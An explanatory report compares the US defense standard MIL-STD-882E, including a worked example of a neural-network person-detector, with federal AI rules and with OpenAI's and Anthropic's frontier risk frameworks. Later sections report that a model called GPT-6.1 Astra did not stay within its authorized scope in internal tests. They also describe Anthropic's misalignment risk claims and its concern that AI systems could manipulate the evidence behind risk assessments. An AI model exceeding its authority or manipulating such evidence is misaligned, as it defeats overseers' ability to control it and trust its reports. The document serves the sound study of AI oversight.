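The index shows how much scrutiny a function needs and is not a risk rating. An index of 1 means that the function needs the most scrutiny, even if its design is excellent. Each index has its own level of rigor, the depth and breadth of analysis and testing that the program must carry out to have enough confidence in the software. If the program leaves any of that work unfinished, a separate table, Table VI, gives the risk level it must record, and the department's acceptance rule determines who must sign.

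| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is unfinished | Who must accept the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing | High | Component acquisition executive, after the users concur |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, and in-depth safety testing | Serious | Program executive officer level, after the users concur |
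| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety testing | Medium | Program manager |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low | Program manager |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category | None | Nobody |

A program manager with unfinished work must either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment for the official who can accept that level of risk. The manager must document the choice, and the program must enter the software's contribution to the risk in the hazard tracking system.

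A program has to record a missing software analysis as a risk even if nobody has found a fault. This is stricter than how the F-35 program office treated missing evidence about its modified ejection seat.

The control category matters as much as the probability letter does for hardware. For a Catastrophic hazard, moving a function from category 3 to category 4 lowers the default risk from Serious to Medium, and the users' formal agreement is no longer required. An engineer who overestimates an operator's chance to intervene could therefore send the decision to the wrong official.

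If the program finishes the tasks, the default no longer applies. Engineers use the results to reassess the hazard, and an optional appendix suggests how to rate any defects they find. The rating depends on how many independent interlocks or human actions remain to prevent the defect from causing a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High if none remain, Serious if one does, Medium if two do and Low if three do.

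### A person-detector on an uncrewed vehicle

Suppose the Army builds a self-driving version of the supply vehicle in the worked hazard record. A camera sends images to a neural network, a program whose behavior depends mostly on weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. If the network detects a person ahead, it commands the brakes. One operator supervises six vehicles and can't react in time, and no other device detects people.

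The hazard is a moving vehicle that fails to brake for someone in its path. This failure could kill, so its severity is 1. Nothing else can intervene in time, so the control category is also 1. Together, these ratings give an index of 1, which requires the program to analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test the detector in depth.

Engineers can do much of this in the usual way. They can specify which people the detector must recognize, at what distance and in what light, trace the signal from the camera to the brakes, and check the ordinary code that carries it. But they may not be able to carry out a code-level analysis of the network. Its weights determine whether it classifies a shape as a person, and reading them one by one wouldn't show which people it will miss.

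One required task is then incomplete, so the program must record a High risk. The program can't pay for the missing analysis because nobody knows how to do it. Before the vehicle drives among people, the program manager must prepare a formal risk assessment, the user representative must concur, and the component acquisition executive must accept the risk. Good test results don't change the default, though they would help those officials decide.

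The program could also change the vehicle so that less depends on the network. The table shows four arrangements, assuming that engineers can't analyze the network's code and that all other work is complete.

| Arrangement | Control category | Index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the detector can stop the vehicle in time | 1 | 1 | High by default |
| An independent laser scanner can also stop it in time | 2 | 1 | High by default |
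| The vehicle moves only if a separate controller confirms that the path is clear, using redundant, independent sensors | 3 | 2 | No default risk, because index 2 doesn't require code analysis |
| The detector marks people on a screen, but the operator doesn't need the marks to avoid them | 4 | 3 | No default risk, for the same reason |

Oddly, the laser scanner in the second row makes the vehicle safer without changing the index, the default risk or the accepting official. The third arrangement avoids the default only if the design analysis of the network is convincing. If engineers concluded that they couldn't analyze its design either, the risk would be Serious and would go to program executive officer level. Giving the operator a screen doesn't help if the operator must brake as soon as a mark appears, because the detector is then in category 2 and the index is still 1.

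A low probability would be hard to establish by testing alone. Suppose each vehicle meets a person in its path 50 times during its life, and every miss is fatal. To keep expected deaths per vehicle below 0.001, the upper limit of Remote in the standard's example bands, the detector must miss fewer than 1 person in 50,000. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take about 150,000 test encounters without a miss.

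Even that result would apply only to encounters like those in the tests. If 10 percent of the people in the field are kneeling, the tests included no one kneeling, and the detector misses 1 kneeling person in 1,000, the overall miss rate is about six times the limit. The expected number of deaths is then about 0.006 per vehicle, which falls in the Occasional probability level, so the risk is High.

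### What the safety bodies have added for machine learning

The standard covers weapons with learned functions but was not written with them in mind. In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a talk at a defense industry conference in October 2023, Green (2023), speaking for himself, said that the standard contained no guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) or machine learning. He also described a January 2021 draft of a successor, MIL-STD-882F, from Air Force Materiel Command. The draft's cover letter described the current guidance on these subjects as "woefully lacking". The draft included an unfinished criticality index for AI.

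Progress on MIL-STD-882F, the successor to MIL-STD-882E, has been slow. In *MIL-STD-882E*, slides on the department's joint working group, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that the group's technical team had found 62 gaps in the current edition. They said the Air Force would publish MIL-STD-882F in increments, but only if the working group recommended keeping the standard and the department's standardization council agreed. A Department of the Air Force (2026) supplement to Air Force safety rules, dated May 1, still cited MIL-STD-882E.

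Separate guidance has developed around the standard. DeLuca and Vega also described an introductory course on AI system safety and an online course based partly on "Machine Learning and Level of Rigor System Safety Guidance". The Navy engineer Bruce Nagy had earlier worked out 14 level-of-rigor tasks for AI. As Green described them, the tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing, and which ones a program performs depends on the confidence it needs. Index 1 requires the same five kinds of work, so Nagy kept code analysis and adapted it to AI.

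Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reported that the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command had begun updating its software safety regulation, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, for AI. The affected parts of the process include the criteria for software control, the level of rigor, and how engineers judge software's contribution to system risk. The office expected to handle systems whose decisions a person can override, but not yet systems whose decisions nobody can override.

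The office also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for dangerous commands as well as broken parts. An engineer considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and all of them apply to the person-detector:

- The detector doesn't command the brakes when someone is ahead.
- It brakes for a shadow while a truck is close behind.
- It brakes too late.
- It releases the brakes before the person has moved away.

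The second case could injure someone even when no component has failed and no one is in the way. A hazard analysis that considered only missed detections would overlook it. Mutuel presented the method as a supplement to the standard's eight elements and warned that it was not a complete solution.

Contractors have proposed additions too. *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* (Devoid and Middendorf, 2024) describes a process developed at A-P-T Research, an engineering company in Alabama. The paper argues that ordinary software safety work can't capture some hazards of machine learning, partly because many software engineers have little experience judging training data. The table lists the Army's and the company's additions beside the conventional work they most resemble.

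| Conventional work | Addition for a learned function | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Define the conditions in which the function will operate, and check that the data represent them | Devoid and Middendorf |
| Architecture and design analysis | Look for unsafe commands across the vehicle, its operators and other systems | Mutuel |
| Code analysis | Examine the training data, and check whether the model is too simple or too complex for its task | Devoid and Middendorf |
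| Safety testing | Keep training and testing independent, and check that validation is comprehensive | Mutuel |
| Monitoring in service | Make the command that receives the system responsible for monitoring it | Mutuel |

An analysis of the person-detector's training data might show that few images include people kneeling. The program could list this as a causal factor in the hazard record, collect more images of kneeling people and test again. That would probably reduce the risk more than any attempt to interpret the model's weights.

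However, the standard lets a program substitute data analysis for code analysis only through alternative tables formally approved under the military department's policy. Its appendix advises that these tables should require at least as much rigor as the originals. Without that approval, the data analysis tasks add to the code analysis but don't replace it, and the person-detector's default risk is still High.

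Retraining also complicates risk acceptance. In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) warned that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalize from particular tests. If the Army retrains the detector every month, the officials who accepted the risk in January have not accepted the risk of the February version. They would need either a new assessment each time or evidence that the previous assessment still holds.

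### Why finished tasks are not proof of safety

One objection to the standard's approach is that it measures effort. A program can analyze every requirement, inspect every line of code, run every planned test and still field a detector that misses kneeling soldiers. The tasks don't yield a failure rate, and the standard provides no figures showing how much safer index 1 work makes software than index 2 work. Green's talk included a related lesson from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that reliable software isn't necessarily safe. Software can follow its specification perfectly and still be unsafe if the specification is wrong.

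Machine learning makes the objection stronger. An ordinary software defect departs from what the programmers intended, and they can usually correct it once they find it. A detector that misses a few people may have no mistakes in its code. Engineers can improve it with more data, but they can't expect to remove every miss.

Completing the tasks was never supposed to prove that software is safe. In Smith's fourth step, a program that has finished them must still use the results to reassess the hazard. Engineers following the appendix must also treat insufficient evidence as a risk, so weak results should not lead to a low rating even when every task is complete. By the appendix's criteria, the risk from the person-detector's misses would be High if there were no other protection, because a single miss could kill someone. A laser scanner that could also stop the vehicle would lower the risk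 to Serious, provided that the scanner and detector were independent.

That reply answers the objection to the standard as written, but in practice a busy program office can more easily show that it has completed a list of tasks than explain why the results are good enough. The criteria based on interlocks are also optional and don't account for how often the detector misses people. In otherwise identical vehicles, a detector that misses 1 person in 100 would get the same rating as one that misses 1 in 100,000.

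Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024), researchers at a Navy information warfare center, offered a way to connect level-of-rigor tasks to safety in *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*. They combined the tasks with AMLAS, a method for building a structured argument that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its intended use. Decision makers can use the argument to see why the evidence supports that conclusion, and the level of rigor to judge how much confidence the evidence deserves. The questions the researchers give them include whether the environment resembles the training data and whether weak rigor undermines any part of the argument.

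For the person-detector, the program would have to argue from its data and tests that the vehicle will brake for the people it is likely to meet. An official could then challenge a specific claim, such as the assumption that soldiers will be standing. This is more useful than knowing only that the code analysis is incomplete. If every powerful learned function is rated High by default, the component acquisition executive can't tell a good detector from a bad one by the rating alone.

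Lange and colleagues pointed out that commanders decide whether to use a learned model in an operation, and the argument would help them too. Suppose the Army trained the person-detector in temperate woodland and a commander wants to use it in snow. The choice of mission is normally an operational risk, but here it also affects how well the detector works, so the acquisition officials and the users would have to consider the risk again.

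### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

A weapon that selects its own targets can also require a separate approval. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Unless exempt, such a weapon must pass a senior review before formal development and another before it enters service.

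The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. Exemptions include some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

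The person-detector doesn't need this review because it only stops a supply vehicle. It would need the review if the Army mounted a gun on the vehicle and let the same network choose people to shoot. The main danger now is that the detector overlooks a person, but with a gun its worst error might be mistaking a civilian for an enemy soldier.

Senior review differs from risk acceptance in several ways:

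| | Senior review | Acceptance of a hazard's risk |
|---|---|---|
| What officials decide | Whether to develop or field an autonomous weapon | Whether to expose people, equipment or the environment to one known hazard |
| What triggers the decision | The weapon's ability to select and engage targets | Any known hazard, with the risk level determining who decides |
| When it happens | Before formal development and before fielding | Before exposure, and again if the risk rises |
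| Who decides | Senior policy, military and technology or acquisition officials | Acquisition officials, with the users' concurrence for Serious and High risks |

The senior reviewers consider matters that a hazard record might omit, such as whether commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Two of the three come from outside the acquisition chain, so they are less responsible for the program's budget and schedule. But they approve the weapon as a whole, and the program still needs the risk of each hazard to be accepted separately. An armed vehicle could pass both reviews and still need the component acquisition executive's signature because its code analysis was incomplete.

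The two processes can draw on the same tests. The Department of Defense issued *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly under the directive's authority. If such tests showed that the armed vehicle often mistook civilians for soldiers, the program would have to record the hazard and have the risk accepted, even if the senior reviewers had already approved development.

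## Who signs for the risk of an AI system: federal agencies and AI developers

MIL-STD-882E covers the software in a weapon, but not the model a civilian agency uses to check insurance claims or the chatbot a company sells to the public. Federal agencies have two other processes for accepting such risks. AI developers mostly follow their own policies, which they wrote partly to comply with new laws in California and the European Union.

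The table shows how four other arrangements handle the main parts of the defense rule: recording each hazard, choosing who signs for the risk, giving users a veto and reopening a decision.

| | Federal information system | High-impact federal AI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What has a record | Each system, with a plan to correct weak controls | Each use of AI | Each model, by category of risk | All covered models together, by type of threat |
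| Does the risk level decide who signs? | No | No, a single threshold triggers the process | No, it decides which safeguards the model needs | Only in part |
| Who accepts the risk | One senior official | The agency, after an independent review | OpenAI Leadership, advised by a safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What say others have | No veto for the people exposed | Appeals for people whom a decision affects | Oversight by a board committee | Review and sometimes approval by the board and a trust |
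| When the decision reopens | At intervals the agency chooses | When a use breaks the minimum rules | When evidence undermines it, with a check every six months | Every three to six months, or sooner for a much riskier model |

Neither OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* nor Anthropic's policy mentions MIL-STD-882E. OpenAI's framework lists international standards, federal guidance on AI and other developers' practices among its influences.

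### The official who authorizes a computer system

Federal agencies have long had an official who signs for the cybersecurity risk of a computer system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *authorizing official* defines this person as one who can "formally assume responsibility for operating an information system at an acceptable level of risk".

The decision whether to authorize a system is one step in NIST's Risk Management Framework (Special Publication 800-37). At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer is the authorizing official. Staff assemble a package of documents about the system. The official then analyzes the risk, chooses a response, decides whether to authorize the system and reports the decision.

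The closest thing to a hazard log is a plan of action, which NIST places in the earlier step of assessing the system's controls. The plan describes how the agency will correct the deficiencies the assessors found. Each entry is a weakness in the controls, such as a missing password check, whereas a hazard record starts with a way that someone could be harmed.

The official accepts risks to individuals, other organizations and the nation as well as to the agency, according to CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a web page that reproduces the relevant control from NIST's catalog. If hackers steal medical records from CMS, the patients bear much of the harm, but they have no user representative who could have refused the risk. According to the same page, authorizing officials either oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the work the system supports. They therefore have much the same conflict of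 interest as a program manager, and the same power to pay for a fix.

A single signature covers the whole system. One advantage over NAVAIR's handling of the Osprey is that the official sees all the weaknesses together and can refuse their combined risk. But the official can overlook one serious weakness in a long package, and NIST's definition doesn't require it to go to a more senior person. The agency also chooses how often to update the authorization, so if the interval is long, an old signature could cover a system that has changed a lot.

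### High-impact AI in civilian agencies

A computer system can be secure and still make bad decisions. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, addressed this risk in memorandum M-25-21 of April 3, 2025. The memorandum is titled "Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust" (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025).

The memo's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* explains that a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, binding or other significant effects on rights or safety. National security systems are exempt, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*, so weapons remain under the defense rule.

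Like the defense standard, the memo uses the phrase "risk acceptance". A copy that the ACLU (2025) posted, which may be a draft, requires agencies to arrange an independent review of high-impact AI uses before risk acceptance. Agencies must also keep an inventory of their AI uses and centrally track the high-impact ones.

Suppose CMS used a model to stop payment on claims that looked fraudulent. The authorizing official would accept the risk that someone could break in and steal the data. The high-impact process would cover the risk that the model stops payment for a treatment a patient needs. The inventory would have one entry for this use, whereas a defense program would probably log several hazards, such as a wrongly stopped payment, a delay in correcting it and a failure that stops all payments at once. The program would rate each hazard and would have to show separately that it had reduced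 each one.

A Chief AI Officer sets up these processes in each agency. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, these officers are meant to be "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The person responsible for catching dangerous uses of AI is therefore also supposed to promote its use. The independent review partly remedies this, as technical review teams do in defense programs.

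People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to remedies or appeals, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. An appeal could restore a patient's payment only after the model had stopped it, and the agency could still use the model on the next patient. In a defense program, by contrast, the users' veto comes before anyone is exposed to the risk.

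Agencies must stop or pause a high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, unless they have a waiver. They had 365 days, until early April 2026, to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They must also publish their risk determinations and waivers with a justification. This is more open than the defense rule, under which the risk assessment of the F-35's ejection seat became public only through a leak.

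### OpenAI: safeguards that depend on the threshold

OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three abilities that could make a model dangerous: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

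OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold. For all three abilities, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

On paper, OpenAI's framework is stricter than the defense rule. Defense officials can accept a High risk even if engineers don't know how to fix the hazard, but OpenAI's framework doesn't let more senior approval replace missing safeguards. However, OpenAI can change its own framework, while a weapons program manager can't rewrite the Defense Department's instruction when a risk turns out to be High. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was changing its framework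 after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

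The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The OpenAI Foundation says that Zico Kolter chairs the committee and that Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI standards for the government, is joining it. The committee is more independent of the company's sales targets than the executives are, but it represents the board, not the people who could be harmed.

OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The document is also the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its threshold for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Every risk above that threshold would still be Catastrophic under MIL-STD-882E, so these risks would differ in the standard's matrix only by probability.

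To accept a risk under this framework, OpenAI compares the model with a set of risk tiers and allows a safety margin. If it can't rule out that the model has reached a new threshold, it may treat the threshold as crossed. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI must mitigate it further before releasing the model. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold.

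Defense programs could usefully copy that last requirement. The supply vehicle's record could have stated that the acceptance would lapse if the emergency stop and the watchdog shared a cause of failure. Somebody might then have checked the power supply.

The framework also has rules for reopening a decision. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", for example by further training or a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception is reasonable only if the new model quickly replaces the old one, since customers may keep using the old model after the new one is released.

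OpenAI OpCo LLC must comply with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board of directors oversees the risk, must comply with the EU code. A regulator therefore knows which company to pursue, but a defense record also identifies the post of the official who signed for the risk.

Posts can disappear, however. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. The *Frontier Governance Framework* had listed the head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. The defense rule is less affected by such changes, at least for Serious risks, because it specifies a level rather than a particular post.

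### Anthropic: two officers, a board and a trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more specific about who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, bases decisions on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report goes through four steps:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report.
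2. Other employees look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors.

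The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the two officers have made it. But both bodies must approve the report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This analysis argues that a company's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models would pose similar risks anyway. A company is most likely to need that argument when the total risk is high, so this requirement is the closest that either developer comes to sending higher risks to more senior people.

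One weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would lose the final say, can influence whether that happens. The officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether marginal risk plays a "major" role or a minor one. In a defense program, the program manager's engineers have a similar influence when they choose between 1D and 1E.

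Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements. But the trust can't refuse the risk itself unless marginal risk plays a major role.

Employees also have a limited role. At least 200 must receive the full, unredacted report. Staff can report violations of the policy anonymously, and reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach a board member. This lets engineers bypass the person in charge, which might have helped on the Osprey program, where the gear assessments stayed mostly within the program office.

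The reports are organized quite differently from a hazard tracking system. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, into a series of claims. Two of the claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely".

In the second claim, Anthropic treats the possibility that it has missed something as a risk in its own right. The defense rule leaves this out because it applies only to known hazards. A double failure of the Osprey's clutches, for example, needed no acceptance until someone realized it could happen. Anthropic's evidence is indirect, because nobody can test for a flaw they haven't thought of. It includes experience with earlier models and with training methods designed to produce bad behavior.

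The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The policy gives a reason to be careful with such material. It recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers consider whether the systems could have manipulated the evidence.

If Anthropic finds that a model used inside the company poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The defense rule would require an official to accept the risk before anyone used the model. Anthropic's deadline is for publication, and the August report also describes a review before internal use, so the two deadlines aren't directly comparable.

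### A shelved release and a crossed threshold

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have reviewed the results and Leadership would have made the decision. It is unclear whether OpenAI followed the framework, which it had begun rewriting weeks earlier.

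A defense program must log a hazard and its rating whether or not anyone accepts the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting a risk but doesn't mention one for refusing it. OpenAI also publishes its assessments when a model launches, so the evidence about a model that never launches may never be made public, even though other developers could learn from it.

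Canceling a release also deals with only one kind of exposure. A model that exceeds its authority can do damage as soon as employees give it access to real computer systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, describes different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These stages resemble the events for which a defense program must accept risk separately. If OpenAI kept testing GPT-6.1 Astra, the defense rule would require someone to accept the risk of those tests too.

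A decision at Anthropic that autumn is better documented. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors on November 10 that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI is likely to have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic based this decision on the pace it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

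Estimates of the acceleration had been close to the threshold for months. Anthropic's August report put it at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from its figures. In the policy's example, normal progress is a ninefold improvement in a year, so twice that pace would produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), and 1.97 times the pace would produce about a 76-fold improvement. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

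As with the Osprey's gears, an important decision depended on a small difference in an uncertain estimate. Outsiders couldn't fully check this estimate because Anthropic had redacted some of its forecasts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration could help others go faster.

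It is less clear what the determination requires of Anthropic. If a model crosses the threshold, it counts as "highly capable" under the policy, and Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* described "highly capable" as a very high bar. Yet the documentation for Anthropic's newest model, dated a day before the filing, says the model probably hasn't met the threshold. The company may therefore have crossed the threshold without having a model that the extra duties apply to. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

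Anthropic's policy requires it to delay development only in limited circumstances. One is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It must then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic slowed its AI development in November, apparently by choice. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that chief executive Dario Amodei had delayed training the next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

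This decision has some features of a good risk acceptance. The public knows who announced it, what he wanted to achieve and when he would review it. But nobody outside the company had to agree to the 14 days, and he could presumably shorten them.

### Whether the defense rule would work for AI

In its policy, Anthropic argues against requiring one developer to meet an absolute standard of safety. It reasons that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful company will lose its chance to do safety research. A defense program rarely faces this problem. If the Army delays its supply vehicle, for example, no competitor will drive a more dangerous one among the same soldiers.

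Critics see this as an excuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduced Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which accuses the company of abandoning its earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own. The argument about marginal risk also has the flaw NAVAIR found in the Osprey's hazard list. Suppose five developers each accept a 0.4 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe because each considers its contribution small. If the risks are independent, the combined chance, which no one has accepted, is about 2 percent per year.

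Commercial pressure makes it harder for executives to refuse a risk. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and OpenAI was preparing to do so in August. Acquisition officials don't own shares that would lose value if their program were delayed, but they do want to stay on schedule. Under the defense rule, a second party without that incentive must also agree to accept the worst risks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would assess certain risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step as well as a commercial release. Like the defense rule, the law would require a decision before exposure and let someone outside the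 developer refuse.

A regulator would be an imperfect user representative. The command that represents Osprey crews has reason to weigh both benefit and risk, because it wants the aircraft's speed and range and also suffers the crashes. A regulator might be blamed for a disaster but not for a medicine that arrives late. A model released in one country can also harm people in another, who would have no representative.

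The lack of agreed probabilities is another obstacle. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 over a model's life, a Catastrophic risk would be 1B on the standard's example bands, which is High. If it means 1 in 10 million, the same risk would be 1E, which is Medium. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that OpenAI favors shared standards for what counts as good evidence. Such standards would help evaluators compare estimates, but there have been too few catastrophes, if any, to show whose estimates are right.

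For weapons software, the Defense Department avoids this problem by choosing who signs based on how much control the software has and what analysis is unfinished. AI developers could use their existing thresholds in the same way. For example, an executive might accept the remaining risk of a model that reaches a High threshold, while the board and a regulator would also have to agree for a model that reaches a Critical threshold. Developers would have to define the thresholds well, and an outsider would have to check the ratings. Otherwise, a company could avoid the extra approvals by deciding that its model fell just short of Critical.
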